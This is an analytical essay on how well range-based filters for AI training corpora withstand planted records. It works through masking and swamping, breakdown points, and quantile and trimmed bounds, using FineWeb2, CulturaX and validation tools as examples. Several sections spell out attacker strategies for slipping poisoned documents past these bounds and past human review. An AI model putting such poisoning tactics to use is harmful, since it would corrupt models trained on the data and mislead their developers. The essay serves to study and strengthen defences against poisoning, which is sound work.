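# How well range-based data checks withstand planted records in AI training data

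## What a range check is and how planted records can affect it

Developers train machine-learning models on very large collections of examples, much of which comes from sources they do not control, mainly the public web. Before training, they run filters that discard broken, empty or repetitive items. Many of these filters are range checks, which accept a record only if some measured value, called the metric, lies between a lower and an upper bound. For example, the record can be a web page and the metric its length in words, or the record can be a row in a table and the metric the number in one column.

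When engineers compute the bounds of a range check from the data, anyone who can add records has some influence over those bounds. This matters because of data poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, cite a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning. They also point to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from the users whose language it was supposed to learn.

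### A table column and a text filter

The simplest range checks apply to columns of numbers. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) reproduces a check on a table of reviews, written for Amazon's data-validation tool Deequ. One of its rules is that the column "year" contain no negative values. An engineer chose this lower bound of zero without looking at any data, and there is no upper bound. Few columns are this easy, since nobody can name the right upper bound for a price or a count of votes without first seeing the usual values. A single data feed can also have hundreds of columns, and Song and He report that engineers manage to write rules for only part of their data. These difficulties make inferred bounds, which a program computes from the data, appealing, along with automatic profiling tools that propose them.

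A text filter works the same way once each document has a numeric score. Word count is the simplest score. A page of four words is probably a menu or an error message, and a page of 400,000 may be a machine log. Another score, perplexity, measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Gibberish scores high and repeated boilerplate scores low, so a filter may need both a lower and an upper bound.

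*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of such filters for web text in more than 1,000 languages. Its metrics include the average number of characters per word and the share of lines that end in punctuation. Sensible bounds differ by language (Chinese words have fewer characters than German words, for example), so the pipeline computes separate bounds for each language. A slice is the part of a corpus that shares one set of bounds.

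People can still set bounds for text by eye. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the team behind the English-only predecessor compared histograms of a better and a worse dataset and picked cut-offs where the worse one had more documents. One resulting rule drops any document in which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. This is a reasonable amount of work for one language, but Penedo and colleagues judged that designing a pipeline by hand for each of a thousand languages would not scale.

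### How a bound comes out of the data

An inferred bound takes four steps:

1. The pipeline measures the metric on every record in some body of data.
2. It applies a rule that turns all those values into one or two numbers, for instance "the mean plus and minus 2.5 standard deviations".
3. It stores these numbers as the bounds.
4. It applies the bounds to records, and rejects or flags each one that falls outside.

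Planted records, which an attacker adds on purpose, affect the bounds in the first two steps. Each contributes a value that the rule cannot distinguish from the others.

A great deal therefore depends on which data go into step 1. Often they are the very data that the bounds will later filter. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) gives a procedure of this kind for word count: sort all the articles in one language's Wikipedia by length, take the lowest values, and compare them with a random sample of the same articles to find a cut-off. The articles under judgement also supply the standard. (In that study the language-specific thresholds brought little gain over simply removing duplicates and text in the wrong script.)

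The alternative is to compute the bounds from reference data, a dataset separate from the corpus being checked. FineWeb2 mixes the two approaches. For two of its three groups of filters, the thresholds come from Wikipedia, or from a language-identification corpus if a language has no Wikipedia. For the third group, which targets repetitive text, they come from the same Common Crawl web data that the pipeline is filtering. Penedo and colleagues chose this mixture by training 207 small models on differently filtered data and comparing benchmark scores, so they did not choose it for its resistance to planted records.

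Reference data can be dirty too, even without an attacker. In one case, an automatic rule chose each language's "common words" from source text. For some languages that text, particularly Wikipedia, contained so much English that many of the chosen words were English.

### What the attacker can do

We assume an attacker can add records to a slice but cannot change or delete other people's records. This fits someone who publishes web pages and waits for a crawler. Cinà and colleagues likewise write the poisoned training set as the union of the clean samples and the poisoning samples.

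The attacker chooses what each planted record contains and so, within limits, controls the value of its metric. Word count is easy to control because the attacker can pad or cut a text to any length. Perplexity takes more effort, but the attacker can run a language model to measure it. The attacker cannot change the code, the choice of metric or the rule.

But the attacker may know the rule. Security researchers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has complete knowledge of the target. Cinà and colleagues recommend testing defences under this assumption because it shows the worst case, even though real attackers often know less. The assumption is realistic for public web corpora. Penedo and colleagues, for example, released the FineWeb2 code and a version of the dataset from before filtering, so an outsider can recompute the thresholds. If the pipeline is secret, an attacker could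 still collect a similar crawl and use it to estimate the bounds.

### Masking and swamping

Planted records can distort a range check in two ways. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives the standard terms for them, masking and swamping. Masking occurs when outliers affect the fit so strongly that the abnormal records no longer stand out. In a range check, this happens when planted records widen the bounds until abnormal records pass. Swamping occurs when good records come to look like outliers, because planted records have shifted or narrowed the bounds until good records fail the check.

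In their small example dataset, five measurements of a length are 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. The mean is 6.29 and the standard deviation is 0.035. A rule that accepts everything within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean gives bounds of 6.20 and 6.38, so a value of 63.1 would fail by a wide margin.

Suppose an attacker adds the value 63.1 to the data before the program computes the bounds. The mean rises to 15.76 and the standard deviation to 23.19, so the bounds become about −42 and 74. The planted value passes, as would any other value between those bounds. Under this rule, a single planted value passes whatever its size, because none of six values can lie more than 5/√6, or about 2.04, standard deviations from their mean.

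Swamping takes more planted records than masking. With the same five good records, the attacker needs ten instead of one. If all ten are 6.25, the upper bound falls from 6.38 to 6.33, and the genuine measurement of 6.34 fails. Each planted value is ordinary, so inspecting the records one at a time would reveal nothing wrong with them.

The two effects can also occur together. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) reports a simulation in which 20 of 200 cases were outliers. After an ordinary least-squares fit, several of the 20 stayed within the cut-off while many regular cases exceeded it, because the outliers had pulled the fit towards themselves. Outliers can shift a bound on one metric in the same way, though regression with many variables is a more complicated setting.

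The two effects roughly match two of the attacker's goals that Cinà and colleagues describe. Masking serves an integrity violation, in which malicious material evades detection and everything else seems to work. Swamping serves an availability violation, in which legitimate users lose normal service. In a training corpus, the filter would throw out good documents, perhaps most of those on some subject or in some style.

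### Planted share and breakdown point

How much an attacker can do depends on the share of records they planted. This share, ε, is the number of planted records divided by the total number of records used to compute a bound. Some papers divide by the number of clean records instead, which gives a slightly higher figure. If 300 of 10,000 records are planted, the share is 3% by the first definition and 3.09% by the second.

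The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest planted share that can push a bound arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's doctoral dissertation of 1968 and its simplified version for finite samples to work by David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, state that version as follows. Take a sample X of h good observations and add n − h arbitrary values Y, so that ε = (n − h)/n. The breakdown point of an estimator T is then

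$$\varepsilon^*(X,T)=\inf\{\varepsilon : \sup_Y |T(X\cup Y)-T(X)|=\infty\}.$$

The addition breakdown point is the smallest share of added values that can move an estimate arbitrarily far, if those values are suitably chosen. Another definition counts replaced observations instead. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) describes both. The addition version fits an attacker who can add records but cannot alter existing ones.

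The five measurements show how far apart two familiar statistics are. Here the attacker adds copies of 63.1:

| Planted copies | Planted share | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.29 | 6.28 |
| 1 | 17% | 15.76 | 6.295 |
| 4 | 44% | 31.54 | 6.34 |
| 5 | 50% | 34.70 | 34.72 |

A single planted value can move the mean by any amount, because the attacker can choose any number, even 63 million. The mean's breakdown point, the smallest share of planted values that can do this, is 1/(N+1) for N clean values, which *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) calls the worst possible. That is one in six here and practically zero with thousands of documents. The median stays within the range of the good measurements until planted values make up half of the total, at which point the attacker can move it by any amount too. No estimator can have a breakdown point above one half if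 adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to its estimate.

A high breakdown point rules out only unlimited displacement, and a much smaller shift in a bound can do harm. The median in the table rose from 6.28 to 6.34, the largest of the good values, without breaking down. Klooster and Nielsen prove a related result for large samples. When the added values all lie on one side, the median settles on a wrong value, and collecting more data with the same share of contamination does not correct it.

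A constant has a breakdown point of 1, so planted records cannot move a bound that an engineer sets by hand, even a badly chosen one. A compromise is to compute the bound from the data but keep it within fixed limits. FineWeb2 keeps a document only if the language-identification program's confidence score meets a threshold. For each language, it sets this threshold one standard deviation below the median confidence, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. Planted documents can move the threshold only within those limits.

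### A slice of 10,000 documents

Five numbers are too few to compare rules for setting bounds on a corpus, so the next example uses a slice of 10,000 documents, 300 of them planted (ε = 3%), with word count as the metric. Among the 9,700 clean documents, the natural logarithm of the word count follows a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, so the median clean document has e⁶, or about 400, words. The attacker can choose the length of each planted document.

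| Standard deviations from the mean | Word count | Clean documents longer than this (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20 | 9,687 |
| −2 | 55 | 9,479 |
| −1 | 148 | 8,161 |
| 0 | 403 | 4,850 |
| +1 | 1,097 | 1,539 |
| +2 | 2,981 | 221 |
| +3 | 8,103 | 13 |

The check uses the logarithm of document length because most pages are short and a few are very long. With raw word counts, one standard deviation below the mean would already be negative.

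These figures are simplified but plausible. In *Beyond Zipf's law*, Serrano, Flammini and Menczer (2009) found that a log-normal curve, the type used here, closely fits the document lengths in three web collections, though the documents were shorter and their lengths more spread out than in this example. For their sample of English Wikipedia, the mean was 5.20 and the variance 1.45 on the log scale. Document lengths in real corpora are less smoothly distributed than any of these curves. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile, a training corpus, were exactly 8,194 characters long.

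Only 203 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in the finished FineWeb2 dataset have at least 10,000 documents, so a slice of that size is not especially small. The 3% is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not an estimate of what attackers achieve in practice.

Even so, planted documents that make up 3% of the dataset can make up a large share of the documents near the usual bounds. Only about 221 clean documents are longer than 2,981 words. If an attacker made all 300 planted documents longer than that, they would account for about 58% of the documents in the upper tail.

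## The case for the observed minimum and maximum

The simplest way to set bounds from 10,000 word counts is to use the smallest and the largest. Several data-validation tools do this, or something close to it, and leave a person to review the result. Their documentation mostly describes accidental errors, such as a failed currency conversion or an impossible age. The approach works fairly well against such errors but badly against planted records.

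### What the tools infer for a numeric column

TDDA's *Data Validation with Constraints* is the manual for a Python library for "test-driven data analysis". The library's discover command reads a table and writes a file of constraints, which for a numeric column include the lowest and highest values in the data. The verify command checks other data against that file. In one example, the input is the first 92 elements of the periodic table, so the file sets 92 as the highest permitted atomic number. The manual describes such constraints as "a starting point, not a finished product" and recommends deleting this one, since the periodic table now has 118 elements.

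The method depends on clean input. *Automatic Constraint Generation and Verification* (2017), a white paper from Stochastic Solutions, the company behind the method, uses "discovery" to mean that the practitioner assumes the example data are good. The program then writes only constraints that all of those data satisfy. For data that may contain errors, the white paper describes a separate mode, "constraint inference", which can mark some of the source records as bad. This mode helped find absurdly high air fares, many of which came from currency-conversion errors.

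The R package validatesuggest is even simpler. Its source file, *R/range_check.R*, computes the minimum and maximum of a column, with no margin and no trimming. By default it suggests only the minimum. The function's help page, *Suggest a range check*, shows that the user has to request the maximum with a separate setting.

ValidateX, a Python tool, proposes bounds by moving the observed minimum and maximum each outward by 10% of the distance between them, or by 1 if all the values are equal. The description in the same source file mentions only "observed min/max", so a user who relies on it would expect tighter bounds. For text columns, the tool also proposes length limits, from one character below the shortest value to ten above the longest.

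Unlike these tools, TensorFlow Data Validation, Google's library for checking machine-learning data, infers no limits for ordinary numeric columns by default. It generates a schema, a file of expectations about each column. Although TensorFlow's overview page lists "ranges" among the things a schema describes, the schema in its tutorial on Chicago taxi trips specifies a type for fares, miles and tips and requires them to be present, but sets no minimum or maximum. According to TensorFlow's list of anomalies, the library reports a number as too large or too small only if the schema already contains a limit. No setting in *tfdv.infer_schema* turns on numeric limits, although users can supply their own function to add them.

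TensorFlow's get-started guide says that the library uses "conservative heuristics" to avoid fitting the schema too closely to one dataset. It also strongly advises users to "review the inferred schema and refine it as needed".

### What speaks for the extremes

A bound set at the largest value seen so far is easy to understand. A reviewer who doubts it can look up the record it came from, which is impossible with a bound such as "the mean plus three standard deviations".

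A check based on the observed minimum and maximum also accepts every value the program has already read. Adding a value to a set never lowers its maximum or raises its minimum, so an attacker who can only add records cannot make the check reject any of those values (swamping).

New clean records rarely fail either. Suppose the bounds come from n clean records, drawn independently from one source, and another clean record arrives from the same source. Before anyone looks at the values, each of the n + 1 records is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one is the largest with probability 1/(n+1). The same holds for the smallest. The new record cannot be both, so the probability that it falls outside the bounds is

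$$P(\text{outside})=\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

If the minimum and maximum come from 10,000 clean records, about 2 of the next 10,000 clean records would fail the check, whatever the shape of the distribution. Ties can only lower this figure. A rule that accepts everything within three standard deviations of the mean rejects more good data. On normally distributed values, it flags about 27 records in 10,000, or 1 in 371 as calculated in *Robust estimators*, a section of an online textbook.

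These small probabilities add up when a record has many columns. If a table has 100 independent columns, a clean record passes the range check on all of them with probability (1 − 2/(n+1))¹⁰⁰.

| Clean records behind each bound | Clean record fails one given column | Clean record fails at least one of 100 columns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.20% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.020% | 2.0% |
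| 100,000 | 0.0020% | 0.20% |

If the columns are related, the last figure can change, but it cannot exceed 200/(n+1). A wide table therefore needs a lot of clean data. An engineer would need about 200,000 clean records to keep the loss below one record in a thousand.

The number of alerts is a bigger problem than the share of lost records. If a second batch is as large as the first, each column produces about two failures on average, regardless of batch size. With 100 columns, clean data alone produces about 200 failures, and someone has to decide how to handle them.

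The derivation also assumes that new records resemble old ones, which is false for anything that grows over time. TDDA's second worked example is a table of bank accounts, where the latest opening date in the sample becomes the maximum. Every account opened after that date then fails the check. The manual recommends removing this bound or replacing it with a rule that the date must not be in the future.

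### One planted record sets the bound

Using the observed minimum and maximum as bounds prevents swamping but makes masking trivial, because an attacker can raise the upper bound by planting one record with a larger value. With n records, the breakdown point is 1/n, the lowest possible. For the slice of 10,000 documents this is 0.01%, and the attacker in the example controls 3%.

Among the 9,700 clean documents in that slice, the longest would typically have about 18,000 words and the shortest about 9. Suppose the attacker plants a document with a log length of 12, which is about 163,000 words. If the tools run on the raw word counts, they propose the following bounds:

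| Tool | Clean documents only | With one planted document |
|---|---|---|
| TDDA | 9 to 18,000 | 9 to 163,000 |
| validatesuggest, default | at least 9 | at least 9 |
| validatesuggest, maximum requested | 9 to 18,000 | 9 to 163,000 |
| ValidateX | −1,800 to 19,800 | −16,300 to 179,000 |
| TensorFlow Data Validation, default | none | none |

Where the tool proposes no upper bound, the planted document has no effect, but a document of 163,000 words would have passed anyway. ValidateX bases its margin on the difference in length between the shortest and longest documents, so the planted document moves both bounds. The new upper bound is 16,000 words above the length of the planted document, and this gap can grow each time a program recomputes the bounds. On raw word counts, ValidateX's lower bound is negative even without an attacker, so that bound rejects nothing.

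The attacker's other 299 documents can now have any length up to 163,000 words, and they do not need to resemble the document that moved the bound.

If a pipeline takes the observed minimum and maximum from the same corpus it is checking, every record passes, whether or not an attacker has planted any. The check is useful only when the bounds come from earlier data that the attacker did not reach. A document of 163,000 words would then fail against a maximum of 18,000.

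Stochastic Solutions mention the underlying weakness in a footnote. They write that a practitioner could add or modify data to make the program generate a constraint with a particular value, but that this "has some obvious dangers". They are discussing a legitimate user who wants a certain bound, but an attacker could do the same thing.

### Mean plus or minus k standard deviations

Another common rule sets the bounds at the mean plus or minus k standard deviations, usually with k = 3. One planted value among the five measurements defeated this rule. FineWeb2 uses a mean-based rule for some of its filters. The rule's breakdown point is 1/n, the same as the observed maximum's, although it looks safer because every record contributes to the bound.

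A group of planted records can also hide itself completely. Suppose a share ε of all records sits at one value, at a distance Δ above the mean μ of the clean records, whose standard deviation is σ. The mean of all the records is then μ + εΔ, so the planted group lies (1 − ε)Δ above it. The variance of all the records is (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ². Dividing the square of the distance by the variance gives z², where z is the number of standard deviations between the planted group and the mean:

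$$z^2=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon\Delta^2}<\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

As Δ grows, z approaches a ceiling and never passes it, because the planted values inflate the standard deviation along with their own distance. The rule flags the group only if z is greater than k. This cannot happen once (1 − ε)/ε is at most k², which means

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

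For k = 3, the threshold is 10%. An attacker who controls 1,000 of the 10,000 documents could give them all the same length, however absurd, and they would all pass. The threshold is 20% for k = 2 and 5.9% for k = 4, so raising k to spare good documents also makes the rule easier to defeat.

Small samples have the same problem, as the single planted value among six showed. In ten records, no value can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, because one record makes up 10% of the sample. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics, Part 1*, gives an example with the logarithms of ten people's incomes. Nine earn roughly $14,000 to $35,000 a year, and the tenth earns about $4 million. The logarithm of the tenth income is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean of all ten, so the rule accepts it. When the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the other nine, it is 19 standard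 deviations from the mean.

The attacker has 3% of the example slice, which is below the 10% threshold, so the rule catches very distant values. With all 300 planted documents at log length 12, the mean rises from 6 to 6.18 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.42. The upper bound rises from 9 to 10.44 on the log scale, or from about 8,100 words to about 34,000. The planted documents still fail, but other documents between 8,100 and 34,000 words now pass. The lower bound also falls, from 20 words to about 7.

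An attacker can exploit this by making some of the documents so long that they raise the upper bound for the others. If 150 of them have 163,000 words and the other 150 have 18,000, the upper bound is about 23,500 words. The filter removes the longer 150 and keeps the rest, which would have failed against the clean bound. The attacker can also get all 300 past the filter by giving them the same moderate length. Solving the formula for Δ shows that a group making up 3% of the data passes at up to 3.59 clean standard deviations above the clean mean, or about 14,500 words.

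The mean-based rule withstands a single planted document much better than the observed maximum does, at least on the log scale. One 163,000-word document among 10,000 documents raises the log-scale bound only from about 8,100 words to 8,150, but raises the bound based on raw word counts from about 3,300 to 6,200. The breakdown point is the same on both scales, so it is a poor guide to how much damage a document of realistic length can do.

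### Would a reviewer notice?

The developers of these tools expect users to review the bounds before applying them. The README of validatesuggest describes its rules as suggestions for domain experts to adjust. A reviewer who saw a maximum of 163,000 words might well find the document it came from, look at it and delete it.

Reviewing the proposed limits works best when a value is impossible. Stochastic Solutions give the example of a program that proposes −38 and 17,031 as the limits for human ages, which nobody would accept. But a maximum of 163,000 words could look plausible, because the web contains novels and a long one can reach that length. An attacker who expects a review can also choose a less conspicuous length, such as 60,000 words, which would still more than triple the clean maximum.

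Some errors are visible only when a reviewer compares several columns. The sample output in the validatesuggest README, for a table of retailers, allows total costs of up to 2,725,410, total revenue of up to 931,397 and profit as low as −222. A retailer with the highest costs would have lost at least 1.79 million, so one of its figures is probably wrong or missing. Each limit looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer could miss the problem even in this list of only ten rules.

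Reviewers also have more practice at loosening bounds than at tightening them. In TDDA's two worked examples, the recommended edits to upper limits on numbers, dates and text lengths all raise or remove them. The only edit the manual presents as tightening a rule deletes "M" from a list of permitted titles. These edits are sensible for the data, but making them does not prepare a reviewer well to spot a maximum that is too high.

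Later alerts do not make up for a careless review. A bound that is too narrow makes good records fail, so somebody investigates, but a bound that is too wide raises no alert. Stochastic Solutions consider skipping the review and dealing with failures as they occur, but concede that this cannot handle a desirable constraint that is missing because the initial data were bad, which is the situation planted records create.

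The observed minimum and maximum are more useful when there is a second dataset to compare them with. TensorFlow's taxi tutorial charts the training and evaluation data side by side and points out that the largest tip differs greatly between them. A reader can see this because there are only 18 columns to compare. The automatic check that follows reports new company names and a new payment type, but not the difference in tips, for which the schema has no limit.

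A careful review takes a lot of work at the scale of a web corpus. Song and He describe data feeds with hundreds of columns, and FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. Five metrics with two bounds each would give the reviewer 18,680 numbers to check. At 30 seconds per number, the review would take about 156 hours, and the reviewer would need some idea of how long words and documents usually are in each language.

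Software could reduce this work by showing only the bounds that lie far from the next-highest value. This would expose a single document of 163,000 words when the next-longest has 18,000. An attacker with 300 documents could fill the gap by spreading their lengths evenly between those two values. A reviewer who removed the longest document and recomputed the maximum would then find another planted document that was only slightly shorter, and might have to repeat this many times before recognising the pattern.

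Review is most reliable when the reviewer knows the right limit independently of the data. A reviewer who is sure that no useful page in a slice exceeds 20,000 words can enter that number, but that means setting the bound by hand, which takes work for each column or language.

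## The case for quantile and trimmed bounds

One planted record can move the observed maximum because the maximum is the value of a single record. A quantile bound depends on the whole sorted list, and a program places it so that a fixed share of the records, β, lies beyond it. With β = 10%, the upper bound is the 90th percentile, and 1,000 of the 10,000 documents in the example slice are longer. Adding one document, however long, moves this bound at most to the next value in the list.

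Trimming works on the same principle. The program first discards a fixed share of the values at each end. The minimum and maximum of the remaining values are quantile bounds. The program can instead use the mean and standard deviation of the remaining values, which gives a trimmed version of the mean-based rule.

With either method, the bound does not depend on how extreme a discarded value is. A document of 163,000 words and one of 163 million each count as one record above the bound, so the attacker's influence depends on how many records they can place on each side.

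### How far planted records can move the bound

Suppose planted records make up a share ε of all records, and some of them, a share p of all records, lie beyond the upper bound. Since β of all records lie beyond it, the clean ones among them make up β − p of all records. Clean records are 1 − ε of the total, so the share of clean records beyond the bound is (β − p)/(1 − ε). The attacker chooses p, which can be anything from 0 to ε as long as ε is below β. Therefore

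$$\frac{\beta-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\;\le\;\text{share of clean records beyond the bound}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

This holds for any distribution of the metric. Sorting word counts also gives the same result as sorting their logarithms, although that choice mattered a great deal for the mean-based rule.

In the example slice, ε is 3%. With β = 10%, between 7.2% and 10.3% of the clean documents lie beyond the bound, whatever the attacker does. Without an attacker, the bound would be about 1,450 words. If all 300 planted documents are very long, the bound rises to about 1,740. If they are all short, it falls to about 1,430, and the filter rejects 1,000 clean documents instead of 970.

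As with the mean-based rule, an attacker can sacrifice some planted documents to raise the bound for the others. If 150 of the 300 planted documents are very long, the bound rises to about 1,560 words, and the other 150 can be up to that length. Under the mean-based rule, all 300 could pass at about 14,500 words each.

The result is very different at β = 1%, where the clean bound is about 4,130 words and only 100 documents lie beyond it. With 90 very long planted documents in the slice, the bound rises to about 8,840 words. With 99, it is about 16,600, close to the length of the longest clean document. With 100, planted documents can fill every place above the bound, and the 99th percentile falls between the lengths of the longest clean document and the shortest planted one, depending on how the software interpolates. With 101, planted documents alone determine the bound. The breakdown point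 of a quantile bound is therefore β.

| Planted share, all very long | Bound at β = 10% | Bound at β = 5% | Bound at β = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,450 | 2,090 | 4,130 |
| 0.5% | 1,490 | 2,190 | 5,290 |
| 0.9% | 1,520 | 2,290 | 8,840 |
| 1% | 1,530 | 2,310 | attacker sets it |
| 3% | 1,740 | 3,110 | attacker sets it |

An attacker with 300 documents could make each one 163,000 words long. The 99th percentile would then be 163,000, and every document in the slice would pass, so the quantile bound would fail completely against masking. It would still limit swamping, because the upper half of the guarantee does not require ε to be below β. At β = 1%, the attacker cannot make the upper bound reject more than 1.03% of the clean documents.

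The table also shows that the same planted share moves a bound further when it lies far out in the tail. A share of 0.5% raises the 10% bound by about 3% and the 1% bound by 28%. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, explain why. They study prediction intervals whose width is a quantile of past errors, and they derive the same range as above in different notation. They then show that the quantile moves by at most

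$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\beta)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,r},$$

where r is the lowest density of clean values near the bound. Where clean records are sparse, r is small and the bound can move a long way. For the example slice at β = 10%, the formula allows a rise to about 1,780 words, slightly more than the actual worst case of 1,740. As with the median, collecting more data does not reduce this shift.

### Trimming more than the filter rejects

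A quantile bound resists planted records only if it rejects many good ones. On clean data, the mean-based rule sets its bound at about 8,100 words. A quantile bound set there would reject about 13 of 10,000 documents, so 14 planted documents could control where it falls. The mean-based rule still rejected 300 planted documents of 163,000 words each.

With trimming, a program can ignore one share of the records when it sets its bounds and reject a different share. Suppose it drops the lowest and highest 5% of the log lengths and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the middle 90%. Cutting off the tails of a normal distribution shrinks the standard deviation to 0.789 of its true value, so the program divides by 0.789 to correct it. On clean data, the mean plus three corrected standard deviations is again about 8,100 words, and the rule rejects only about 0.1% of documents.

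Now the attacker adds the 300 documents of 163,000 words each. The program drops all of them among its top 500 values, so 300 long clean documents that it would otherwise have dropped stay in the calculation. The bound rises to about 10,300 words, compared with 34,000 without trimming.

This is a much better result for the same attack, but it assumes that log lengths are normally distributed. If the real distribution has longer tails, the factor of 0.789 is wrong and the rule rejects more good documents than intended. The protection also ends when the planted share reaches 5%, because planted documents can then fill the whole trimmed portion at one end.

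### CulturaX

The clearest large-scale use of quantile bounds is a training corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 167 languages. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *CulturaX*, built it by merging two collections of web text, mC4 and OSCAR. They filtered the documents with twelve metrics:

- number of words, number of characters and number of lines
- character repetition ratio and word repetition ratio
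- the ratios of special characters, stop words (very common words such as "the") and flagged words from a blocklist
- confidence of the language-identification program
- perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia
- two measures of how much of the document consists of short lines

For the earlier ROOTS corpus, BigScience had native speakers of 13 languages choose the thresholds by looking at samples of a few thousand documents. Nguyen and colleagues objected that this was expensive to extend to more languages and that the samples were too small. Some of the thresholds lay almost outside the range of values in the full data, so those filters removed almost nothing. A threshold set at a percentile avoids this problem because it always falls within the range of the data.

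Nguyen and colleagues calculated percentiles for each metric from each language's own documents, using a 25% sample for languages with a lot of data, such as Spanish and Russian. They tried five pairs of percentiles (25 and 75, 20 and 80, 15 and 85, 10 and 90, and 5 and 95) and chose the 10th and 90th because these gave the best data quality for a sample of languages. Each metric has only one bound. The filter removes documents below the 10th percentile on metrics where high values are good, such as language confidence, and above the 90th where low values are good. Document length is in the second group, so the length filter removes long documents and never short ones.

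They did not choose these percentiles with an attacker in mind, but the guarantee still applies. To control one bound, an attacker would need to plant about a tenth of a language's documents. That is hardly feasible in English, which has 5.8 billion documents, but it may be feasible in a small language. However, the same planted documents can push the bounds of several of the twelve metrics at once, since one document can be long, repetitive and full of special characters.

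### The cost of twelve filters

The metric filters reduced the corpus from 13.47 billion documents to 8.31 billion, a loss of 38.3%. The whole pipeline, which also removed duplicates and pages from blocked sites, discarded 46.48%.

If the twelve filters were independent and each removed 10% of clean documents, together they would remove 72% of them (1 − 0.9¹²). The actual loss is much smaller because the same documents tend to fail several filters. A document with too many words usually has too many characters too. Together, the twelve filters remove more documents than four independent filters would, but fewer than five. If each filter removes 10%, a rejected document fails about three on average. Some filters probably remove less. For example, when more than 90% of documents contain no flagged words, the 90th percentile is zero and fewer than 10% of documents exceed it.

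The 38.3% includes the junk the filters are meant to remove, so the loss among good documents should be lower, but these counts don't show by how much. A quantile bound removes a fixed share of a slice whether it is full of junk or has none. Among the 42 largest languages in CulturaX, the metric filters removed between 34% of documents (Bangla) and 48% (Romanian). Penedo and colleagues later included quantile rules among the candidates they tested for FineWeb2.

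An attacker can make quantile bounds reject only slightly more clean documents than they already reject without an attack. With a planted share of 3%, each filter can reject at most 10.3% of the clean documents instead of 10%. A smaller β would reduce this loss but also weaken the protection.

### Whose pages fall beyond the bound

The losses fall more heavily on some people who write for the web than on others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creators. They extracted topics, occupations and locations from these pages, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. For most of the filters that produce a score, they simulated removing the 10% of pages with the lowest scores, which is a quantile bound with β = 10%. A filter unrelated to topic or occupation would remove about 10% of every group.

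One filter that, like CulturaX, used perplexity under a Wikipedia model removed 24% of pages from women's fashion sites and 23% from online stores. A classifier looking for text like Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. Most of the "quality" classifiers thus partly select by subject. For instance, those trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news sites. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower.

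Location mattered most for the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because many of the Eastern Asian sites sell industrial equipment, and such pages score badly everywhere. But Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. Some of these pages mix languages, and in others the filter misclassifies the names of products, people or places as another language.

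Fixed bounds have similar effects. Lucy and colleagues also tested DeepMind's hand-written rules for its language model Gopher. These rules removed 47% of the women's fashion pages and 19% of the law pages. The uneven losses therefore come largely from the choice of metric. The researchers tested each filter separately, so the study does not show how the losses add up when a pipeline applies several.

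Swamping can still remove a small group of clean documents entirely, because the quantile guarantee applies only to the slice as a whole. In the example, the attacker could make the filter reject 30 more clean documents. If those 30 were all the pages on a minor subject, the filter would remove that subject completely, while the total loss would rise only from 10% to 10.3%.

### A limit for any rule

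A quantile bound that withstands a planted share of 3% has to reject about 3% of the data. Kearns and Li proved a general result in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that explains why a rule cannot do much better without further assumptions.

In their model, an algorithm has to learn which items belong to a set from examples, some of which an adversary has replaced. The adversary knows the algorithm and the correct answer. If the algorithm must misclassify less than a share a of the items inside the set, and less than a share a of those outside it, it can only tolerate a share of malicious examples below

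$$\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

For a = 10%, the limit is 9.1%. More computing power or more examples cannot raise it. The result requires only that the possible sets include two that partly overlap and together do not cover everything. Ranges of values, such as 50 to 1,000 words and 100 to 2,000 words, meet this condition.

The proof constructs two situations in which the algorithm receives the same data but the correct answers differ. The argument also works for a single upper bound. Suppose 9,700 documents in the slice have ordinary lengths and 300 have 20,000 words. The attacker may have planted the 300 long ones, or they may be genuine court judgments and the attacker planted 300 documents of ordinary length. A rule that uses only the lengths must produce the same bound in both situations. If the bound admits documents of 20,000 words, all the planted ones pass in the first situation. If it excludes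 them, the filter loses 300 of the 9,700 good documents, or 3.1%, in the second. With a = 3.1%, the limit of Kearns and Li is 3%, exactly the attacker's share.

A quantile bound comes as close to this limit as possible. β must be slightly larger than ε to keep the attacker from setting the bound. The filter then rejects at most slightly more than ε/(1 − ε) of the clean documents. Setting this loss equal to a and solving for ε gives a/(1 + a) again. A check that also has a lower bound needs the same β at both ends, so its worst-case loss is about twice as large.

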